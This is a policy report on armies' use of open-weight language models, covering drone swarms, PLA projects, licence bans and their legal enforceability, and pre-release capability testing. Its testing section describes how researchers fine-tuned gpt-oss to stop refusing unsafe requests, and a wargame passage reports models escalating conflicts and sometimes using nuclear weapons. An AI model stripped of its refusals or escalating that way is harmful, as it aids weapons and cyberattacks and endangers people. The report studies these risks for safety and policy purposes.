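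A language model is too slow to approve every turn a drone makes, so the work has to be divided. In an illustrative case, a model generating 30 tokens a second takes 5 seconds to write a plan of 150 tokens. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 100 metres in that time and could hit an obstacle before the answer arrives. Models that reason at length take longer. An answer of 2,600 tokens, about the average for EdgeRunner 20B, would take almost a minute and a half to generate at the same rate, and the drone would fly more than 1.7 kilometres in that time.

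Fast control therefore has to run separately on each drone, while the language model runs on the ground or on a larger aircraft and sends new tasks only occasionally. This also makes the swarm less vulnerable to jamming, because the drones can keep following their last instructions when the link fails.

*Scalable UAV Multi-Hop Networking via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2025) is a civilian study of drones that relay communications. The language model proposes where each drone should go, and a checking program rejects positions that are out of bounds or out of reach. The researchers use these proposals to train a small control program for each drone. In flight, the drones run only the small programs, so the language model causes no delay.

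Other researchers try to shrink the language model until it fits on the drone. *Hybrid Distillation with CoT Guidance for Edge-Drone Control Code Generation* (2026) describes severe difficulties in running the most advanced models on board and proposes distillation to address them. Even then, the small model writes control code that other software on the drone has to run.

Language models have also helped to train programs for simulated air combat. *Recent Advances in Transformer and Large Language Models for UAV Applications* (2025), a survey, describes a project that fine-tuned ChatGLM2-6B to help decide which actions should earn points during training. The resulting program won 70% of missile fights between pairs of aircraft. The survey lists the project's limits as high cost, dependence on good training data and a restriction to fights with at most two aircraft on each side, which is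 far from managing a large swarm.

The survey also mentions SwarmChain, which combines Llama 2 with another open-weight model, StableLM, to control a swarm. Many of the other projects it covers use GPT-4 or similar closed models, which are better suited to university experiments than to use in combat.

The main benefit of a language model is that one person can direct many drones in ordinary words and change the plan without drawing new routes on a map. The main danger is a misread order. If the model drops the instruction about the village, the program that assigns the sectors cannot detect the omission, and the drones will follow the faulty plan precisely. Missed constraints were also the most common cause of legal violations in *WARBENCH*. A sensible design would show the commander the forbidden areas on a map before the drones set off, which takes a few seconds and catches the worst mistakes.

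### Chinese plans for drones and swarms

Chinese sources describe shrunken recognition models and language models for swarms, but most of the evidence ranks low on the scale. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes two recognition models from research papers. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones, so that the drones could analyse live video and support targeting decisions after losing contact. In a 2026 study, researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a distilled recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and uncrewed submarines.

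Distillation suits recognition because the uncertainty of the large model, or teacher, is useful for training the student. Suppose the teacher assigns an image probabilities of 70% for "truck", 25% for "armoured carrier" and 5% for "bus". A simple label would give the student only the answer "truck", while these probabilities also show that this truck looks much more like an armoured carrier than like a bus. Training reduces the cross-entropy, −Σ *q* ln *p*, which measures the gap between the two models, where *q* is the teacher's probability for each class and *p* is the student's. If the student starts with 50%, 30% and 20%, the cross-entropy is 0.87. It falls to its minimum of 0.75 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

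Compression can make a model much smaller. *Towards Edge General Intelligence* (2025), a survey of civilian work, mentions a network that researchers cut to 1.3% of its original parameters. But a small model trained to imitate a larger one also learns the larger one's mistakes, and a simulated sea battle is an easier test than a real one with waves, glare and smoke.

The Reuters investigation does not say that the two recognition projects copied the abilities of closed American models, although it deals mainly with Chinese researchers who did. A military laboratory can also distil a large vision model that it has built or downloaded.

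The most specific document on language models in swarms is a 2025 patent filing from Beihang University, which is known for military aviation research. Reuters reports that the university is using DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions when it targets "low, slow, small" threats, meaning drones and light aircraft. The filing shows that the university has a design, but not that anyone has flown it. Interception also leaves little time for a language model. If two drones fly toward each other at 20 metres a second each, they close 200 metres in the 5 seconds that the illustrative plan takes. DeepSeek could reasonably assign groups of drones to defend different areas, but it would be a poor choice for guiding the final approach.

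The PLA request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster" is evidence of demand. McFaul and Bresnick do not give its date, the number of vehicles or a supplier. They suggest that such a system could help coordinate drone swarms, but the quoted phrase would also cover ground vehicles and boats. Reuters saw about two dozen other tenders and patents for drones that recognise targets or fly in formation, and most of that work could rely on vision models and conventional control software without a language model.

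Such plans may not lead to a working system. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented Grom, a large drone that was supposed to direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Three years later Grom was still in development. Bondar found no public evidence that Russia had ever used a swarm of this kind, and Ukrainian soldiers had not seen one either.

Norinco's P60 is stronger evidence than the patent and the tender because the company has at least shown a product. Norinco unveiled the military vehicle in February 2025 and said that it could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour, with DeepSeek "powering" it. But the unveiling was promotional, and Reuters reported no independent trial or delivery to the PLA.

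The public description does not explain what DeepSeek does in Norinco's P60. At its advertised speed, the vehicle would travel almost 70 metres if a language model took 5 seconds to respond, so DeepSeek is unlikely to be doing the driving. It more probably interprets instructions or helps to plan routes, while other software handles the driving. Norinco unveiled the vehicle only a month after DeepSeek released R1, which left little time to design it around that model. The company may have added a fashionable language model to a vehicle that could already drive itself.

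## Licences and acceptable use policies

Developers can attach legal terms to the model weights they publish. The licence gives permission to copy, change and share the model. An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, but binds users only if the licence or another contract makes compliance a condition. Meta and DeepSeek have both used such terms to ban military use. DeepSeek dropped its ban in January 2025, about a month before the first known PLA procurement document that names its models, so most of the PLA's DeepSeek projects probably don't breach any licence.

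### Terms for the main model families

| Models | Terms | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (February 2023) | Research licence for approved applicants | Banned |
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 (July 2023 to April 2025) | Community licence that includes an acceptable use policy | Banned, with exceptions for the US and some allies |
| BLOOM and Stable Diffusion (2022) | Responsible AI licences | No general ban |
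| DeepSeek models up to the first V3 (November 2023 to December 2024) | DeepSeek's own licence | Banned |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) and the V3 update of March 2025 | MIT licence | No limit |
| Qwen3 (April 2025) | Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy | No limit in the licence |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | Users must obey the law |
| Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 (2024 to 2025) | Google's own terms and prohibited use policy | No general ban |
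| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | Apache 2.0 | No limit |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | No limit in the licence |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Model License | Not mentioned in Meta's announcement |

Meta's ban on military use is the best known. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has users agree not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for a list of purposes. Daily Maverick (2024), which carried Reuters' story on ChatBIT, quotes the part of Meta's terms that covers "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The terms also prohibit weapons development and activities subject to US defence export controls. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* contain the same ban.

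Meta's acceptable use policy places its military clause under a broader ban on activities that risk death or injury, so a contractor could argue that summarising maintenance manuals for an air force is allowed. Meta seems to read the clause more broadly, since it mentioned Oracle's work on aircraft maintenance documents when it announced its exception for US forces.

The policy has legal weight because the licence makes it a condition. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* incorporates it by reference, and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow it. Meta also restricts some rights by location. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, companies and individuals based in the European Union get no rights to the multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text. Meta could exclude Chinese users in the same way, which would put civilian universities like those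 that worked on ChatBIT in breach even when they had no military partner.

Responsible AI licences (RAILs) also include a list of forbidden uses and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same limits. The BigScience project wrote one for BLOOM, and the image generator Stable Diffusion has a similar one. Their lists deal mainly with harm to individuals, such as discrimination and unsafe medical advice. DataExa, the Chinese contractor whose military platform included BLOOM and Llama, would not break BLOOM's licence merely by selling to the PLA, but it would break Llama's.

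DeepSeek's earlier licence closely resembled a RAIL, with a ban on military use added. Chae and colleagues confirm the ban, but their statement that the licence applies to all DeepSeek models except the distilled ones is out of date. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires only that users keep the copyright notice, and released an updated V3 under the same licence two months later. The first V3 still carries the ban, but a PLA unit that wanted to comply with the terms could download the newer version.

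Chae and colleagues point out that the licence of the original base model still applies to DeepSeek's distilled models. If the "DeepSeek-70B" in the PLA laboratory's request of May 2025 was the Llama-based version, Meta rather than DeepSeek would have grounds for complaint about the laboratory's use of the model.

Alibaba combines a permissive licence for most Qwen models with a separate usage policy on its website. Chae and colleagues report that the policy covers high-risk uses, abuse of the platform and the protection of minors, and that violations can lead to warnings or removal. Those penalties can affect customers with an Alibaba account but have little effect on someone with a copy of the weights. The researchers mention no military ban in their summary for Qwen, but they also leave out the one in Meta's policy for Llama 4, so the omission is weak evidence that Alibaba has no such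 ban.

In its usage policy for gpt-oss, OpenAI asks users to obey the law and does not ban military work, so EdgeRunner could adapt the model for soldiers without special permission. Google's earlier terms for Gemma gave the company the right to restrict use by anyone who broke its policy, but Google cannot enforce this on an isolated network. Google switched to the Apache 2.0 licence with Gemma 4.

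Meta has moved in the same direction with its smaller models. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under Apache 2.0. *Meta AI*, a guide to Meta's models by the cloud company Baseten, says that a usage policy also applies. The larger Muse Spark Open has a new licence, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

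Ultralytics publishes YOLOv5, a vision model used on drones, under the AGPL. This licence allows any use but requires anyone who distributes a program containing the model to give recipients the program's source code. A Ukrainian company that sold the army an encrypted targeting module built on YOLOv5 would have to give the source code to the army, but not to the public or to a Russian who captured the drone. Ultralytics also sells a commercial licence without this requirement.

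### How common use policies are

In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 307 (61.4%) had a permissive licence, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63). Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

Military bans are rarer still. The 106 models include 17 versions of Gemma, whose policy contains no general ban on military use. That leaves at most 89 models, or 17.8%, that could ban it, and some of those have RAILs that do not mention the military.

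The researchers did not count Qwen's usage policy, because neither the licence nor the model cards (the pages that describe each model) mention it. Qwen accounts for 96 of the 500 models, so counting its policy would raise the share of models with a policy from 21.2% to 40.4%. But leaving it out makes sense in a study of whether policies can bind anyone, since a person who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face may never learn that the policy exists.

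Another 75 models had no explicit licence. If copyright protects weights, people who download these models have no clear permission to use them for anything. In theory that is stricter than Meta's ban, but a developer that did not choose a licence is unlikely to sue over unauthorised use.

The percentages count every model equally, whether it is a powerful chatbot or a small tool for sorting text, so they do not measure how much AI use falls under each kind of licence. They also predate Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer.

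### Why Apache 2.0 leaves little room for use limits

The Apache Software Foundation published version 2.0 of its licence in 2004, for ordinary software. Section 2 gives everyone a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the work. Section 4 sets conditions for people who distribute it, such as including the licence and marking the files they changed. No section limits what people may use the work for. The licence therefore permits an army to download and use a Qwen model released under it, and section 4 does not apply if the army keeps the model on its own servers.

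Alibaba's usage policy would have to withdraw part of that permission, and to rely on the policy, Alibaba would need to show that the army had accepted it as a separate agreement. Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 leaves "no doctrinal room" for limits on use. They wrongly cite section 9 as evidence that users need not accept the licence. That section covers warranties that a distributor may choose to offer. They may have meant section 9 of the GPL, a different licence. The mistake does not affect their conclusion, which rests mainly on the broad rights in section 2 of Apache 2.0.

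A developer can avoid a conflict between its licence and its acceptable use policy by writing the limits into the licence. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 with an acceptable use policy attached. Such a licence would no longer be open source in the strict sense. It would also work only for new models. Alibaba, for example, cannot withdraw the rights it has already given to users of Qwen3.

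Apache 2.0 also lets people set their own terms for their modifications. EdgeRunner can therefore sell its version of gpt-oss without publishing the weights, and a Chinese contractor can do the same with a military version of Qwen.

### Enforcing a ban in court

Even a clear military ban, like Llama's, is hard to enforce. A developer can sue for breach of contract, but the claim requires the user to have agreed to the terms. It can also sue for copyright infringement without such agreement, but that claim fails if copyright does not protect the weights.

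**Notice and assent.** American courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, and are more sceptical of terms behind a link. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the shop had only linked on its website. They also cite *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), in which the court did not hold people to terms that they would have found only by scrolling below the button they clicked to download free software.

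Meta asks people who download Llama through official channels to accept its licence, which gives the company good evidence that they agreed. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, but a person who gets the file from someone who ignored this rule may never see the terms. Meta's acceptable use policy states that anyone who uses Llama agrees to it, but this clause does little to help Meta against someone who has not read the policy.

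An American contractor would find it hard to deny knowing the terms of the Llama licence. One of its employees probably accepted them under a company account, and the licence requires a company that distributes a Llama-based product to display "Built with Llama" prominently.

No court has settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Chae and colleagues think weights are less likely to be protected than source code, because copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose a model's data and design, but training software sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

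If copyright protects weights, developers have a useful precedent in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways. An appeals court held that breaking the conditions of a free licence can infringe copyright. Meta could then sue someone who got Llama from a third party and never agreed to its licence. Without copyright protection, Meta would have to rely on a contract, which generally binds only the people who accepted it.

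Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model answers, so it would need other evidence to prove that someone broke the licence. In a lawsuit against an American company, a court can order the company to hand over emails, contracts and computer logs and make its staff testify under oath, but a foreign army would ignore such an order. ChatBIT was unusual because the researchers named their base model in a journal.

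The Llama licences from Llama 2 onwards require disputes to be heard in California courts. An American contractor has little basis to object to this, but a foreign army can claim immunity. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally bars suits in American courts against foreign states, including their armed forces.

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes an exception to immunity for commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court remarked that even a contract to buy bullets is commercial, because private companies also buy goods under contract. Meta could argue that a foreign army's acceptance of a software licence is commercial too. The army's lawyers would reply that the dispute is really about intelligence work, which is a function of the state. Meta would also need to show a sufficient link to the United States, such as a direct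 effect there. Losing control of a model that it gives away might not count as one.

DeepSeek would have a simpler choice of court if it wanted to enforce its old ban on military use against the PLA, because its licence specifies Chinese law and the courts of its home city. But it is hard to imagine DeepSeek suing its own country's armed forces for using a Chinese model.

Winning a case against the PLA might achieve very little for Meta. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects a foreign state's military property from seizure, and Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. A judge could order the PLA to delete a model, but nobody could check whether it had done so on an isolated network. A claim against a private Chinese supplier such as DataExa would mostly avoid the immunity problem, but Meta could collect money only if the supplier had assets within the court's reach.

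An American contractor that breaches Meta's licence takes a much greater risk. A court can order it to stop using the model and to pay damages, though Meta might struggle to prove that the misuse of a free product caused it a large financial loss. The contractor's customers could also complain that it had sold them software it had no right to supply. These risks give most companies enough reason to ask permission first.

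Under US law, if a contractor infringes copyright while working for the government with its consent, the copyright owner can sue only the government, and only for money. Meta therefore could not use a copyright claim to stop the Pentagon from building Llama into a weapon. It would need a contract claim against the company that had accepted the licence, and a court might be reluctant to halt a defence project to enforce the licence terms of a free model.

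### ChatBIT and Meta's exceptions

When Reuters asked Meta about ChatBIT in November 2024, Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, said any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But Meta introduced that policy with Llama 2. If the researchers used Llama 1, as their wording suggests, the older research licence applied instead. That licence also banned military purposes, so the use was probably unauthorised either way.

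Because ChatBIT was built on Llama 1, it is unclear whether its developers ever agreed to Meta's licence. Meta originally gave Llama 1 only to researchers who applied for it, but someone posted the weights online in March 2023, about a week after the announcement. How the ChatBIT team got its copy is not explained in public accounts. If it used the leaked file, it would not have had to agree to Meta's terms, and Meta would have had only an untested copyright claim against part of the Chinese state.

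Meta's second reply, in a statement that Meyer quotes, was that the alleged role of one outdated model was "irrelevant", given China's investment in AI and the open models that Chinese companies were already releasing. This is a reasonable argument about harm, and it is supported by the fact that the PLA now mostly names Chinese models in its tenders. But it also makes Meta's ban look less important, because a company gains little by suing over its own model if an army can easily switch to another.

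Some members of Congress disagreed, including Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who cited ChatBIT as a reason for export controls on AI. Such controls would replace a company's own rule with a law.

Meta announced its exception for US defence agencies and their contractors on 4 November, three days after Reuters published its story. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Microsoft. Gizmodo's *Meta wants you to know it really loves America after China militarized* calls the exception a shift away from Meta's own policy. Meyer doubts that ChatBIT prompted the decision, because a company could not arrange so many partnerships in a few days, but thinks Meta was partly trying to head off that kind of criticism.

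*Meta expands Llama AI access to U.S. government and defense partners* reports that the exception also covered Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence closely with the United States. In September 2025 Meta extended it to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and European Union institutions.

Meta announced these exceptions but left the ban in its policy. The Llama 4 policy, released five months after the first exception, still forbids military use and does not mention allies. Other governments and their partners can email requests to Meta, which says it considers them case by case. Meta did not name Israel or Ukraine among the excepted countries. If Genie, the Israeli army's chatbot, runs on Llama, the army would have needed individual permission to comply with the terms.

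A ban on all military use can express a general objection to war, as Joseph Redmon's withdrawal from vision research did. Once Meta made exceptions for the United States and its allies, its ban became a way of choosing which armies may use Llama. That is easier to defend to the US Congress than to a neutral country whose defence ministry wants to use Llama to translate documents.

### The value of a ban that armies can ignore

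Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers" because they did not stop PLA researchers and gave nobody a way to hold them accountable. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also says that enforcing the ban remains a challenge. The ChatBIT case fits this description, and none of the news reports on it mentions a lawsuit.

Developers have also been vague about enforcement in general. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) draws on a 2023 survey of ten leading developers, some of which offered only closed models. All ten published rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they took enforcement action. A developer that enforces its rules in secret may still catch violations, but other users learn nothing from those cases.

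Defenders of use policies can point to companies and universities that obey them. When the Vicuna team released its chatbot in 2023, it initially published only the differences between its weights and Llama's, because Meta's licence did not allow it to distribute the original weights. Users had to get Llama separately and combine the two files. A PLA laboratory would not have done this, but the example shows that some engineers change their plans because of a licence even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

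A licence can also support the removal of files from public websites. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against a project that helped people download the leaked Llama weights, and GitHub took the project down. That enforcement concerned distribution, not military use. American law shields hosts from liability if they comply with such notices quickly, so a developer can often get a file removed without proving in court that copyright protects it. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosts should also restrict models that people repeatedly misuse, and should make users acknowledge safety information before downloading.

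Takedowns are useful against someone who publishes an altered model, but an army that has downloaded the original has no reason to publish its own version. A usage policy was also unlikely to deter APT28, the Russian hacking unit that sent requests to a Qwen model, because it was already breaking other countries' criminal laws.

A ban on military use works best against law-abiding companies, most of which do business in countries friendly to the developer. This was awkward for Meta, whose ban could keep Lockheed Martin from using Llama while Chinese researchers used it anyway. Meta's exceptions removed much of that problem, but they also exempted many of the users most likely to obey the ban.

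Another question is whether a company should be making this decision. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that private limits on conduct need to be clear and proportionate, and that they are easiest to justify when society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. Most people agree that child abuse and fraud are wrong, but there is no similar agreement that a democratic country's army should be barred from using a model to summarise its own reports. A narrower ban, for example on software that selects human targets without a person's approval, might win wider support, but it would be harder to enforce than a ban on all military use because the developer would have to prove what a particular system does.

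Commercial competition is pushing American developers towards fewer limits. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again as Zuckerberg media blitz emphasizes* (2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Glimmer, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that American open models were needed to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. A business choosing between similar models has good reason to prefer Apache 2.0 to a custom licence that its lawyers must study. If Meta attached Llama's old terms to a small model, it would lose some of those customers and gain very little control over the PLA, which can use Qwen.

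## Capability tests before release and the decision to publish

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test whether the model would help someone cause serious harm. The developer chooses a harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and a set of tasks that require the same skills. It gets the model to perform as well as possible on those tasks, then compares the score with a threshold and with the scores of models that anyone can already download. It uses the results to decide whether to publish the weights, delay their release or withhold them.

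A developer has to test retrained versions of a model as well as the version it plans to release, because other people will retrain it. The developer also can't undo a mistaken release, because nobody can recall the copies. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, which Z.ai released in 2026, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month. Many were probably automated or repeated, but an army needs only one copy to use the model.

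### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train an equally good model from scratch.

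The researchers first trained the model not to refuse, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked, and gave it questions on biology and chemistry. They also had o3, a closed OpenAI model, insert mistakes into laboratory instructions and trained gpt-oss to find them, because it trailed human experts most at this task. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a program or crack a code to find hidden text.

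OpenAI calls its threshold level of ability "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with it. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, ran further biology tests.

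| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | About level or slightly better on three, clearly better on one |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About the same on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
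| Five simulated networks | Both failed every time without hints | Not compared |

The training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing its refusals didn't help. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time or stopping too early.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either area. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It found that another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss on most tests, and it published the weights.

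This was a much harder test than checking whether a model refuses bad requests. The comparison was also cautious, because the researchers did not retrain the rival models, so the results probably overstate gpt-oss's lead.

The cyber result is less reassuring when the user is a state. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Repetition can make up for much of a model's weakness. A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. On a live network, the failures would probably alert the defenders, but an intelligence service looking for flaws in its own copy of an enemy's software can fail repeatedly without alerting them.

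Later evidence also suggests that a test of this kind can underestimate what further training will add. According to its model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai's engineers know their own model well and used far more varied training tasks than OpenAI's 264 challenges, so a typical attacker could not easily repeat this, though a large state might. Published weights also stay available while training methods improve, so a model judged safe to release using 2025 methods may no longer look safe in 2027.

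### Government tests in 2026

Governments now test open-weight models too, and US tests concentrate on Chinese models. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 (CAISI, 2026). According to a summary by Signal and Syntax, the evaluation put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

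In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured cybersecurity lags of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short cyber tasks, whereas CAISI found a lag of eight months across several subjects. A single figure for how far Chinese models lag therefore means little unless the test is named.

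ExploitBench gives the most direct comparison. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The American and British institutes used ExploitBench in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and Z.ai used it to test its own models.

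| Model | Availability | Score in government tests | Score in Z.ai's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Weights public from June 2026 | 21.4% in one test, 24% in another | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Weights public by August 2026 | 32% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Weights public by September 2026 | – | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations from April 2026 | 57.2% | – |

The two sets of scores agree well enough for a rough comparison. GLM-5.3 scores a few points below Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had considered too risky for general release.

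NIST's CAISI concluded on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues also tested the model for Anthropic and found that it could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic sells competing models, but its finding is consistent with the ExploitBench scores. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity.

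An outside test gives a better idea of the model's limits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but never finished the other ten.

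Most of the government results arrived too late to influence a release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. The Kimi K3 results came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the institutes to a few tests. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and did no malicious fine-tuning, which made its work less demanding in this respect than OpenAI's study. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse.

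*Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, calls for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The assessment would help American companies decide whether to use a new model, but a foreign army could still download the model on the first day.

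### Tests of planning, targeting and swarm control

The published tests leave out most of what armies want from AI. Probasco and colleagues studied Chinese military requests in nine areas: command, control, communications, computers, cyber, intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting. Developers routinely set danger thresholds for only one of these areas, cyber.

OpenAI tracked three categories of risk when it released gpt-oss: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's covered those risks as well as nuclear weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and AI that resists human control. None of the three set a threshold for planning military operations, choosing targets or directing swarms. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test these abilities either,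 although the US government listed "conventional military capabilities" among the subjects for a testing task force it set up in November 2024. The task force may keep such results classified.

Without direct tests, analysts have to guess at a model's military abilities from other scores. According to Huxiu's summary of the CNAS study, leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but the figures it gives beside that claim are from software benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro. These scores are weak evidence, because a model that fixes programs well may still overlook a river on a map or an order to spare a village.

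Researchers have tested models' planning directly. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory had versions of GPT-4 plan a battle in a modified copy of the video game StarCraft II. The models wrote plans in seconds and scored better than older AI methods, but lost more of their own troops. *WARBENCH* compared models, including open-weight ones, on the quality and legality of their tactical decisions. A developer could run either test before release.

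Other wargame studies measure how a model tends to behave. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional countries. All five models, including Llama 2, escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave models and more than 100 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions, sometimes choosing more aggressive ones.

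Such results should worry a commander who plans to rely on a model, but they are less useful for deciding whether to publish one, because an army can change a model's tendencies by fine-tuning it, much as OpenAI's researchers removed refusals. To decide, the developer needs to know how much better an army would perform with the model.

A developer could test how much a new model would help with military planning by fine-tuning it on military doctrine and giving it to some teams of staff officers but not to others. Experienced officers would then grade the plans without knowing which teams had used it. Suppose a team takes six hours to write an acceptable plan without AI, four hours with the new model, and four hours and ten minutes with a Qwen model that is already public. The new model saves two hours compared with having no AI, but only ten minutes compared with what the army could already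 download.

A similar test for drone swarms could give the model a commander's order and count how often it assigns a drone to a forbidden area. Target recognition is harder to cover with such a system, because drones mostly use small vision models whose developers publish no danger thresholds.

Testing a model's military capabilities before release would be expensive and would require military officers, whom few AI companies employ. Publishing a detailed test could also help the armies the developer is worried about, because a contractor could train a model to score well on it.

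### Why a military threshold is hard to set

Even a good planning test would not let a developer separate military capabilities from civilian ones, because the skills are the same and only the users and purposes differ. A model that schedules fuel convoys for a brigade can also schedule relief trucks after a flood, and one that summarises reports about a foreign fleet can also summarise reports about fishing.

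Biological weapons are an easier case, but not a simple one, because most of OpenAI's biology tests consisted of harmless questions about laboratory work that a medical researcher might also ask. Still, few people need step-by-step help in making a dangerous pathogen, so a developer can refuse that help without disappointing many customers. By contrast, a developer that refused to publish any model able to translate, summarise and plan would have almost nothing to publish.

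OpenAI's biology threshold is also of little use for judging how much a model would help states, because it measures help for novices. A government weapons programme already has trained biologists, and a model that gives an amateur little help might still save those biologists six months.

Any threshold strict enough to keep useful tools from armies would have had to be in place years ago. The ChatBIT team found a 2023 Llama model worth adapting, and EdgeRunner built its military assistant on the smaller gpt-oss model. OpenAI's worst-case study did not cover use as a military assistant.

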